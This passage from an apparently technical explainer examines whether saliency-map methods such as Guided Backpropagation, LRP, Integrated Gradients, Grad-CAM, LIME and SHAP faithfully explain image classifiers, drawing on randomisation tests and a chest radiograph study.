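The label test compares two trained networks, which avoids the possible objection that a network with random weights is an odd thing to explain and that its maps hardly matter. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the MNIST and Fashion MNIST training sets, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained small networks until they matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. With no connection between shape and label, a network can only do this by memorising individual images. On new images,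 the networks' accuracy was no better than guessing.

They then made maps of the same test images with the properly trained network and the one that had memorised noise. The gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but remained plausible. For a handwritten 0, most of the digit still had positive attributions, although the network had never learned what a 0 looks like. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many attributions changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly visible. An analyst who saw only these maps might well accept them as legitimate explanations.

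Adebayo and colleagues argue that if someone retrained the network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and got the same map, the original map could not have explained anything about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

### The resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply, without any training or connection to a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which failed the randomisation tests, resembled the edge detector's output most. Multiplying the photograph by that output, which blacks out everything except the edges, produced pictures much like the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

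This helps to explain why people trusted the maps. A picture of a bird's edges outlines its beak and wings, so it seems to show that the network used them to recognise the bird. On a chest radiograph, the edges include the ribs, the border of the heart and the margin of an opacity, all of which a radiologist might expect a network to use.

Even the plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a very simple network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse one with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ is

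$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly grey area, the nine neighbouring positions are either all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge, some are on and others off, and the value differs. The edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter consists of random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar happens in networks with many layers, and the plain gradient did pass their tests on such networks.

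### Guided Backpropagation as a copy of the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave VGG-16 a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the predicted class and for several classes picked at random. The gradient maps differed greatly from class to class, but the Guided Backpropagation maps were almost the same for all of them. Nie et al. argue that this is because Guided Backpropagation reconstructs the input image, or parts of it.

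The argument is easiest to follow for a network with one layer of random filters, whose outputs feed into the logit through random weights. Consider a small patch $y$ of the image. A filter $w_i$ is active on the patch if $w_i \cdot y$ is positive, which holds for about half of the filters. The backward pass adds up the active filters, each multiplied by its weight $V_i$ in the logit. For the plain gradient, $V_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the filters cancel and the sum is noise. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals, and what remains is

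$$\sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot y > 0} \max(V_i, 0)\, w_i \;\approx\; c\, y$$

for some positive constant $c$. Every filter in this sum points at least slightly in the direction of the patch, and every one counts positively. In all other directions they scatter at random and average out, which leaves a copy of the patch. Repeated over all patches, this produces a copy of the image. Nie and colleagues prove that the copy becomes as exact as one likes as the number of filters grows. The result is the same for every class, and it needs no training at all.

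Small filters make this happen in practice. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a random network without local filters, where each unit takes all 150,528 image values as input, 4,096 units produced only noise. Even with a smaller image and 70,000 units, the copy was worse than that from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

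Training makes the copy selective because the first-layer filters of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges activate few of them and drop out of the map. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Each further convolutional layer with trained weights removed more of the background from the map. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the final layers, which decide between the classes, were trained or random. Randomising only the first layer made the map blurry. Sixt and colleagues also found, after correcting the bug, that the maps depend on the early layers and hardly at all on the late ones.

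Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but the Guided Backpropagation map was almost unchanged and still showed the panda.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends the result to several other methods, showing under weaker assumptions about the random weights that discarding negative signals pulls their maps towards the input. Zheng and colleagues interpret this more favourably, concluding that such maps show the input information the network uses for its decision and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for each pixel. This would explain why the maps do well in tests that cover parts of the image. On this interpretation, though, the maps reveal little about a particular diagnosis.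 By the paper's own theorem, the map of a one-layer random network is approximately the whole image, which a radiologist already has.

### Rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that the problem extends well beyond Guided Backpropagation. They tested a group of methods that replace the gradient with a quantity called relevance. The best known is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which starts with the logit and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that contributed to it. One popular rule passes back only positive contributions. Each step back then multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and repeating this over many layers loses information about where the relevance started.

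A toy network with two units in each layer shows the effect. Suppose that each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. If the explanation for pneumonia begins with all the relevance on the left unit, the shares after each layer are

$$(1,\,0)\;\to\;(0.6,\,0.4)\;\to\;(0.52,\,0.48)\;\to\;(0.504,\,0.496).$$

If the explanation for a collapsed lung starts with everything on the right unit, it ends at (0.496, 0.504). After only three layers, two opposite starting points have produced almost the same map. The product of the layers' matrices approaches rank 1, which means that every starting vector ends up along the same line and affects only the length and sign of the result. Rescaling the map for display removes the length. Negative entries can prevent this convergence because they allow contributions to cancel instead of always blending.

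Sixt and colleagues measured this on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a deeper network, using 200 ImageNet photographs. They made maps for the correct class and for a random one. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that collapse and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. They also fed two unrelated random vectors into the backward pass at a late layer and tracked them towards the image. With nearly every relevance method, the cosine similarity of the two vectors reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

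The exceptions were an LRP rule that is equivalent to gradient times input, and DeepLIFT, which compares the image with a reference image and passes back the differences. DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative relevance but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause. They agree with Nie and colleagues that Guided Backpropagation loses information from the later layers for a different reason, its additional ReLU. The collapse doesn't affect Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME or SHAP, which don't change the rules of backpropagation, though Sixt and colleagues add that these methods may have other limitations.

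They suggest three reasons why few people had noticed. People can easily blame the network when a map seems unreasonable. Most test photographs contain a single object, so nobody sees that the map for a second class would look the same. And for some applications, it may not matter much that a map ignores the later layers.

### How the image dominates gradient times input

Gradient times input keeps the information from the later layers, but multiplying by the input can hide it. This invented example uses four pixels of a radiograph, two in the dark background and two in a bright opacity, with gradients from a trained network and from the same network with random weights.

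| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Product, trained | Gradient, random | Product, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background 1 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 | −3 | −0.06 |
| Background 2 | 0.05 | −2 | −0.10 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Opacity 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | −2 | −1.20 |
| Opacity 2 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.90 |

The sizes of the two sets of gradients have a rank correlation of 0. After the multiplication, both maps have large values in the opacity and small ones in the background, so the rank correlation of the sizes rises to 0.8. With the signs included, it is only 0.2, because the random network's map has a negative value at the first opacity pixel, which means evidence against the disease.

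A program that displays only the size of each attribution would highlight the opacity in both cases. One that uses separate colours for positive and negative values would at least show that the first opacity pixel's attribution had changed sign.

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a real image by two random vectors instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image dominated the products, especially when much of the image was black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies averaged gradients by the pixel values, so the image can dominate its maps too.

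### What a failure rules out and what a pass leaves open

Every explanation method is unaffected by some changes to the model or the data, and Adebayo and colleagues propose rejecting a method if it is unaffected by changes to something the task depends on. A map that stays the same when the last layer is randomized can't help an engineer find out why the network classified an image as pneumonia rather than another disease, because the last layer produces that classification. If a map stays the same when the network is trained on shuffled labels, it doesn't show what the network learned about the relation between image and diagnosis.

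A map that fails the test can still contain information. Guided Backpropagation reveals something about which patterns get through the early filters. A map from an untrained network may also reflect the architecture, which is not neutral. Other researchers have used random convolutional networks to remove noise from images without training data. Some uses may not need the later layers. Sixt and colleagues give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease.

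A method that fails these tests on one network does not necessarily fail on another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed when all the weights were made random, giving higher scores to larger changes. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on a second detector and 1 on the third. Guided Backpropagation modifies only the gradient at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there it behaves like the plain gradient. On the detector with the lowest score, the random weights produced a checkerboard pattern, which raised the SSIM between maps even though the pattern had shifted across the image. The scores come from only 15 images, but they are a good reason to test a method on the network that a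 hospital uses. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object more generally that the choice of tasks in the original experiments confounds the results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of such methods, still gives Guided Backpropagation as its example of a method that fails.

Passing the randomisation test establishes less than failing it. The plain gradient passes, even though it fails on Sundararajan and colleagues' function that levels off. Part of Grad-CAM's result follows directly from its formula. In a network like CheXNet, Grad-CAM weights the feature maps in proportion to the output layer's weights, so randomising that layer is bound to change how the maps are combined. This proves that the Grad-CAM map depends on the learned weights, but not that covering the red region would lower the logit.

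Randomisation tests also compare a working network with one broken by randomisation, a difference that any accuracy check would reveal. A hospital engineer is more likely to need to distinguish between two networks that are equally accurate on the hospital's own X-rays, where one relies on the lungs and the other on the letters that the portable X-ray machine prints in the corner. A method can pass every randomisation test and still produce the same map for both networks.

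## Randomisation tests on medical images, and the dispute over what they prove

Adebayo and colleagues ran most of their tests on photographs, digits and pictures of clothing. Chest radiographs vary less, since one patient's film looks much like another's. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied a randomisation test and three other tests to eight methods on such films. Although Adebayo was a co-author and helped write the randomisation code, some verdicts contradict the original ones, most plainly for Guided Backpropagation, mainly because the two teams defined a pass differently.

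### Eight methods on two sets of chest radiographs

In the preprint *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues used 10,675 radiographs from a public collection on pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse, and 14,863 from a collection on pneumonia. The first collection includes pixel-by-pixel outlines of each pneumothorax, and the second has rectangular boxes around the pneumonia. On each set they trained an Inception v3 network and a DenseNet-121, the design behind CheXNet. All four networks classified the films well, with AUCs between 0.889 and 0.936. The AUC is the chance that a film with the disease scores higher than one without it.

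The eight methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients (Smooth IG), Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI. XRAI divides the image into segments, scores each with Integrated Gradients, and builds the map by adding the segments with the highest attributions first.

Arun and colleagues tested how well each map overlapped the marked abnormality, whether it changed when they randomised the network's weights, whether a second network of the same design gave a similar map (which they call repeatability), and whether a network of a different design did (reproducibility).

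They measured overlap by the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUPRC. Choose a threshold and count every pixel above it as highlighted. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of outlined pixels that the map highlights. Lowering the threshold step by step traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area beneath it is approximately

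$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall at the $n$-th threshold. Suppose an abnormality covers two pixels and the map ranks them first and fourth. The map reaches a recall of 0.5 with a precision of 1, and a recall of 1 with a precision of 0.5, so its AUPRC is 0.75. A perfect map scores 1. A large map of random numbers scores about the share of the image that the abnormality covers.

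Applying the AUC to pixels would have made the maps look better than they were, because nearly all of a radiograph is background and a map scores well by ranking it low. On the pneumothorax films, Smooth IG had a pixel AUC of 0.640 (0.5 is chance) but an AUPRC of 0.024.

That was the lowest score for any explanation method on the pneumothorax set. XRAI had the highest, 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained on the outlines to mark a pneumothorax, reached 0.404. On the pneumonia set, the lowest-scoring method was the same, at 0.160, and XRAI was again the highest, at 0.519. A RetinaNet, which learns to draw boxes, reached 0.596. The higher scores of the U-Net and RetinaNet are unsurprising, since the classifiers being explained were trained only on yes-or-no labels.

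Of the eight methods Arun and colleagues tested, only XRAI did better than an "average mask" on both the pneumothorax and pneumonia sets. They made the mask by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation sets into one map of where the disease usually sits, and used it for every test patient. It involves no network and takes no account of the individual patient. On the pneumothorax set it scored 0.142, which was significantly better than four of the methods and statistically level with Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. On the pneumonia set it scored 0.465 and beat seven of the eight.

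A saliency map can overlap poorly with the outlined disease and still be faithful to the model. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn that a tube predicts the diagnosis. Much of the tube may lie outside the outline, and a map that faithfully marked it would score lower. Arun and colleagues raise this problem themselves and accept that saliency maps were not designed to outline disease. But clinical researchers use them that way, and the low scores are strong evidence against doing so.

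A different kind of randomisation test compares how well the maps overlap the boxes for trained networks and for networks with random weights. On the pneumonia set, training improved the overlap for the gradient, Grad-CAM, XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM, but made no significant difference for Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation. For SmoothGrad and Smooth IG, the overlap was better with random weights than after training.

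### A pass mark taken from other patients

For the main randomisation test, Arun and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3 from the output layer downwards, as in the original experiments, and compared the maps by SSIM. Adebayo and colleagues had set no numerical cut-off, but Arun and colleagues derived one for each method by averaging the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps, each pair made from two different films using the trained network. A method passes if, once every layer is random, the SSIM between a film's new and original maps is below this average.

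| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomisation | Pass mark | Verdict | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomisation | Pass mark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.173 | 0.200 | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | Fail | 0.253 | 0.315 | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | Fail | 0.230 | 0.212 | Fail |
| Smooth IG | 0.567 | 0.501 | Fail | 0.324 | 0.600 | Pass |
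| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | Pass | 0.369 | 0.542 | Pass |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | Fail | 0.723 | 0.646 | Fail |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | Pass | 0.234 | 0.299 | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | Pass | 0.494 | 0.564 | Pass |

Five methods failed on the pneumothorax set and two on the pneumonia set, and Arun and colleagues give the same counts in the abstract of the published version. XRAI, which was best at finding the disease, failed on both. Its segments are a likely cause. If XRAI divides a film into the same segments whichever network it is explaining, its maps of that film for two different networks will share many borders.

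On the pneumothorax set, the gradient failed with an SSIM of 0.250 and Guided Grad-CAM passed with 0.409, although the gradient map had changed more. This happens because each method has its own pass threshold, which is more lenient for methods whose maps look much the same for every patient. A single cut-off of 0.5, which Arun and colleagues use for repeatability, would reverse three verdicts. Integrated Gradients would pass on both sets, and the gradient would pass on the pneumothorax set.

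Some of the margins are also very small. Guided Backpropagation passed on the pneumothorax set by 0.004. If the reported spread of 0.076 is a standard deviation over the 50 pairs, the pass mark is uncertain by about 0.01, more than twice that margin. Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 and the gradient failed by 0.011, so a different sample of 50 pairs might well have changed the count of five.

An earlier paper by the same group shows how much the results depend on the set-up. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) randomised an Inception v3 network trained on the same pneumonia collection. They compared maps by Spearman's rank correlation and by the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the map and the box, divided by the sum of their areas. Grad-CAM deteriorated strongly as the weights became random. The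 gradient, Smooth IG and XRAI did not deteriorate significantly, so they failed the test, and they also failed when the researchers retrained the network on randomly flipped labels. The gradient and Smooth IG both pass on this collection in the later study. The different measure may explain the change, but the earlier network was also more accurate, with an AUC of 0.98.

### Why Guided Backpropagation passes

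Guided Backpropagation was the best-known failure in the original experiments, but it passes on both sets of radiographs. The teams measured at different stages of the cascade, which largely explains the conflict. Arun and colleagues report that the SSIM for Guided Backpropagation fell below the threshold only when they randomised the last remaining layer, the one nearest the image, and they based their verdict on that stage alone.

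This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that the maps depend mainly on the early layers. Such a method will pass a randomisation test if the score is measured only after every layer has been randomised, but fail if it is measured after randomising just the output layer.

Arun and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that Guided Backpropagation has limited sensitivity to the trained weights, but their table still lists it as passing. They also cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated it highly as an explanation, so the pass could mislead readers who already like the pictures it produces.

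### Maps from equally good networks

To test repeatability, Arun and colleagues trained a second Inception v3 on each set and compared the two networks' maps of the same films. On the pneumothorax set, the SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, and only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5. No method exceeded 0.5 when the second network was a DenseNet-121. Scores were higher on the pneumonia set, where repeatability ranged from 0.270 for SmoothGrad to 0.836 for XRAI. Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI stayed above 0.5 on that set even when the second network was a DenseNet-121.

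Two separately trained U-Nets agreed far more closely, with an SSIM of 0.976, and two RetinaNets reached 0.802. Part of the U-Nets' agreement probably comes from blank areas, because a network that marks only the pneumothorax leaves most of the image empty, and windows that are empty in both outputs score 1.

On the pneumothorax set, SmoothGrad maps from two trained networks had an SSIM of 0.176, but maps from a trained network and a random one had an SSIM of 0.565. For XRAI the figures were 0.643 and 0.814. With both methods, a trained network's map was more similar to a random network's map than to the map from another trained network that performed equally well, so SSIM in these comparisons does not measure what a network has learned about pneumothorax.

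Low repeatability also does not prove that the maps are wrong. Two equally accurate networks may use different parts of an image, in which case faithful maps would differ. Arun and colleagues concede that interpretations need not agree across models, though they consider some agreement desirable. Agreement would be convenient for a hospital that retrains its network every year, but the fidelity of each map has to be checked on the network that produced it.

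### Noise, and layers that keep their weights

Binder and colleagues' objection that SSIM favours noisy maps follows from its formula. If two patches have the same average brightness and no covariance, the score reduces to

$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2}$$

With $c_2 = 0.0009$ and a variance of 0.05 in each patch, that comes to about 0.009. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as covariances are not negative, an uncorrelated pair of maps has the lowest expected score possible for pairs with the same patch averages. A method that generates random dots would therefore come close to the best possible result.

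This is a serious problem for any ranking of methods by how far their SSIM falls. It affects the study of radiographs less, because each method's pass mark is calculated from its own maps and falls when they are noisy. The gradient, for example, had the lowest SSIM after randomisation on the pneumothorax set and still failed. However, a method that produced pure noise would pass about half the time, because its maps would have the same SSIM, apart from sampling error, whether they were compared with maps from a randomised network or with maps for another patient.

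Their other objection is that a faithful map should keep some of its structure while the lower layers keep their trained weights. It rests partly on an experiment with VGG-16, in which they kept the trained weights up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times, using different random numbers each time. The maps, made with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, still marked the outline of a fish, a golf ball and the hole, and still left out the surface of a lake and the grass. A map of what layer 12 responded to, made without the upper layers, already left out both. The same feature maps also tend to matter after the upper layers are randomised, because a feature map with large values is likely to contribute strongly to the output even when the weights above it are random.

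Randomising a layer's weights barely changes the output of some networks. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a block's input directly to its output, so the signal can bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single convolution in its last group of layers, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones and the explanation map stayed largely the same. A method that produced a completely different map in that case would misrepresent a network that had changed little.

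None of this explains the failures on radiographs, because Arun and colleagues judged the methods only after randomising every layer, including the lower ones. That choice also allowed Guided Backpropagation to pass. Any single score risks one of two errors. If it is taken early in the cascade, it may fail a faithful method whose maps rightly keep some of their structure, and if it is taken at the end, it may pass a method that ignores the upper layers.

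Binder and colleagues also mention a finding that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading randomisation test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. But when Arun and colleagues compared raw maps of radiographs, signs included, Integrated Gradients failed on both datasets. On the pneumonia set, it failed by only 0.018.

### Whether the task decides the verdict

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) treat the randomisation test as a question about cause and effect. They argue that researchers can blame the method for an unchanged map only after ruling out the images as the cause, which the original tasks do not allow. In images of handwritten digits, for example, the background is uniformly black and everything informative lies in the strokes, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond mainly to the strokes. Their maps would then look alike even if the method reported each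 network correctly.

Arun and colleagues used the same methods, network design and pass rule on both collections of radiographs, so the results can be roughly compared. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Smooth IG fail on pneumothorax but pass on pneumonia. The gradient's change in result could be chance, but SmoothGrad's is too large for that, with an SSIM after randomisation of 0.565 on pneumothorax and 0.253 on pneumonia. SmoothGrad's formula was the same for both, so its result must depend on something in the radiographs or the trained weights. This supports Yona and Greenfeld's warning against drawing general conclusions about a method from one task, but it doesn't show that the pneumothorax failures were false alarms.

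Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs to the test. The first averages each map over many slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, so that random speckle no longer lowers their similarity. The second measures the complexity of each map by the entropy of its values instead of comparing pairs of maps. The complexity should rise once all the weights are random.

SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies, so the radiograph results suggest how the first repair would behave. For the gradient, averaging widened the margin of failure on the pneumothorax set from 0.011 to 0.251, and the margin of passing on the pneumonia set from 0.027 to 0.062. With Integrated Gradients, however, averaging turned a narrow failure on the pneumonia set into a comfortable pass. The repair removes some of the ambiguity that noise causes, but the result still depends on the task.

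The entropy test doesn't use SSIM or need a pass mark set from other patients. But a rise in complexity shows only that the trained network's map was simpler than the random network's. A method could produce that rise by drawing a neat outline of the heart for every trained network and noise for every random one.

### The test in use in 2026

Researchers still run the test, some with better controls than the original had. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, Valerio and Ticona (2026) took six pretrained networks, three convolutional and three vision transformers, and trained only a final linear layer on each. They did this 25 times per network, with different data splits and starting weights. Their ceiling for the randomisation test was the correlation between maps from one half of the 25 layers and maps from the other half. For a floor, they used the map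 of a different animal photograph from the same class.

The ceiling was between 0.950 and 0.983. When Valerio and Ticona put random weights in the final layer, the correlation with the original maps fell to between 0.025 and 0.191 over 24 images. Two of the six networks fell below the floor. When they randomised only the last block of the pretrained network, the correlations over 12 images were similarly low, between −0.070 and 0.105. The maps came from Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks and from a product of gradients and activations for the transformers.

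By contrast, LeGrad, which builds its map from the gradients of a transformer's attention weights, produced nearly the same maps after the last block was randomised. Their correlations with the originals were 0.958, 0.938 and 0.957 on the three transformers, although the predicted class had changed in 8, 4 and 6 of the 12 images. The correlations fell, to between −0.060 and 0.122, only after the cascade had gone through the whole network.

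Binder and colleagues' argument might defend LeGrad, because vision transformers have skip connections around every block, so some of the map should survive randomisation. This defence is plausible for the second transformer, which still gave its original answer for 8 of the 12 images. It is much weaker for the first, which did so for about 4, as expected from random guessing among three classes. Yet the first transformer's maps stayed about as close to the originals as maps from two halves of the properly trained layers were to each other. Valerio and Ticona dropped LeGrad and displayed the other maps.

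They call passing the randomisation test "a weak guarantee" and don't claim that the maps that pass mark lesions. Their caution is justified, because a simple classifier given each photograph as sixteen coloured blocks still recognised 65% of the foot-and-mouth cases. A network could be using the same differences in how people took the pictures, and its maps would still pass.

Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, applied the cascade to a network that outlines brain tumours. They made the maps with Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values by averaging gradients at points between a baseline and the image. Over 47 patients, similarity to the original map fell from 0.978 to 0.611 under randomisation. This meets the only benchmark they give, that attribution should degrade, but 0.611 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar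 the maps of two different patients typically are. By Arun and colleagues' rule, the method passes if that similarity is 0.7 but fails if it is 0.3, because the random network would then still be producing much of the same picture.

### Experiments that could decide it

The disagreement about how much a map ought to change could be tested experimentally. A researcher could randomise the top layers of a network trained on radiographs, cover each region of an image in turn, and record how much the logit changes. Repeating this with the intact network would give a second list of regional effects, and the correlation between the two lists would measure how much of the original dependence had survived. If that correlation were 0.6, a method whose maps for the two networks correlated at 0.95 would change too little, and one whose maps correlated at 0.05 would change too much, even though the usual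 test would give the second method the better score. Repeating the comparison at each stage of the cascade would also settle the dispute over which stage to measure at.

Any such experiment should include controls that explain no network, such as an edge detector, a generator of random dots and the average mask. If a version of the test passes one of them, it needs fixing before anyone uses it on Grad-CAM. Comparing maps from retrained networks would give a ceiling for similarity, and comparing maps from different patients would give a floor. These would show whether a similarity of 0.6 is high or low for a given method. With enough pairs of films, the verdict would not depend on a difference in the third decimal place.

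To answer Yona and Greenfeld, researchers would have to control what the network learns. They could make two training sets by adding letters to the corner of some films, choosing only films with pneumonia for the first set and random films for the second. Only a network trained on the first set could use the letters to predict pneumonia, and blanking them out would confirm which network relied on them. The researchers would then give both networks the same test film, letters included, so a difference between their maps could not come from the image. The covering experiment has a separate problem. A film with a grey square over one lung is unlike anything in the network's training data, and that alone may change the logit.

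## Why LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM only approximate a network

LIME and SHAP use only a network's outputs on images with some regions covered, and they reduce those outputs to one number per region. Grad-CAM uses the uncovered image, but it averages the gradient over each feature map before using it. Each method therefore loses information at a specific step, and a few lines of arithmetic can often show what is lost.

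### Two models with the same attributions

Two hypothetical models use only two regions of a film, an opacity in the lung and the letters in the corner. Model A outputs 1 if both regions are visible and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 0.5 for each visible region. Both models give the intact film a score of 1.

SHAP averages the effect of revealing a region over both possible orders. In model A, the opacity and the letters each add 0 when revealed first and 1 when revealed second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. In model B, each region adds 0.5 in either order, so both Shapley values are again 0.5.

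LIME fits a linear function to the scores. If the four combinations count equally, the best fit gives each region a weight of 0.5 in both models. Only the constant term differs (−0.25 for A and 0 for B), and the map does not display it.

| Visible regions | Model A | Linear fit to A | Model B | Linear fit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Opacity only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
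| Letters only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The two models therefore get identical maps. But covering the letters lowers model A's score from 1.0 to 0, and lowers model B's by only 0.5. An engineer who concludes from the map that the letters contribute half the score would be right about B but would underestimate their effect on A by half.

The quality of the fit, measured by R², does distinguish the two models. R² is the share of the variation in the scores that the linear function reproduces. Model A's scores have a total squared deviation of 0.75 from their mean, and the fit leaves squared errors of 0.25, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 0.67. For model B it is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME's users can estimate how faithful the surrogate is from the masked images, and they suggest displaying the estimate. The engineer could then see that the map of model A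 is missing something, though not what. The engineer would get no such warning from SHAP's attributions, because they add up to exactly 1 for both models.

Assuming equal weights is reasonable for a real radiograph, although LIME normally gives more weight to images with little hidden. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) sets out the default weights. With only two superpixels in the whole image, the mask that hides both would get a weight of about 0.0003, and model A's attributions would rise to nearly 1 each, so its map would differ from model B's. But a real radiograph has dozens of superpixels, and nearly every random mask hides about half of them, so the weights hardly vary and the attributions return to about 0.5.

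Garreau and Mardaoui derive LIME's attributions for a detector that outputs 1 only if every part of a shape is bright enough. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each gets an attribution of about $1/2^{p-1}$, which is 0.5 for two superpixels and 0.125 for four. Their runs on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masks each, matched this prediction. The Shapley value would be $1/p$, or 0.25 for four. Yet removing any one of the four reduces the score to 0. Cutting the same shape into smaller pieces therefore makes each piece look less important, although the model has not changed. Garreau and Mardaoui call LIME's explanations of such detectors meaningful, which is fair in that LIME picks out the superpixels the detector needs, but the size of the attributions is misleading.

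### Superpixels, sampling and masked images

LIME can only assign attributions to regions drawn by its segmentation algorithm. The default algorithm, quickshift, doesn't use anatomical information. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared quickshift with three other algorithms on biological images and found that the regions LIME marked as relevant varied strongly. These regions agreed least with those a person had marked when LIME used quickshift, and most when it used Compact-Watershed. This agreement measures localisation, so it doesn't show which segmentation gave the most faithful map. The variation alone is a problem, because a hospital that changed only the segmentation algorithm could get a different explanation of the same prediction.

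*LIMEcraft* (2021) calls LIME unsafe for many medical images because the algorithm that divides the image into superpixels does not identify what the image contains. Noise can also greatly change the sizes of the superpixels, and therefore the areas that LIME marks. The paper proposes letting the user draw the regions by hand. These regions would make anatomical sense, but a radiologist who outlines only the structures she already suspects will get attributions only for those.

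Some cues are spread across the whole image and do not fit into any superpixel. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding one patch leaves the brown tint everywhere else, so LIME does not attribute the label to any patch. Similarly, if a scanner made every film slightly brighter, a model could use the brightness as a shortcut, and LIME would probably miss it.

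Sampling adds another error. A hundred superpixels allow $2^{100}$ masks, and LIME scores 1,000 of them by default. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the attributions converge as the number of masks grows, but the number that guarantees a given precision rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels multiplies it by 128. Fewer masks may well be enough in practice, but LIME's attributions remain estimates, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook their uncertainty.

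The two shortcuts that Lundberg and Lee offer for hidden regions can add errors. The first treats regions as independent, so it fills a hidden right lung from other patients' films without checking that they match the visible left lung, and a child's chest may get an adult's lung. The second treats the model as linear, so it scores one film with average values filled in instead of scoring many fillings and averaging the results. Neither shortcut adds error for a linear model with independent features, where the attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the average, but that isn't guaranteed for a deep network.

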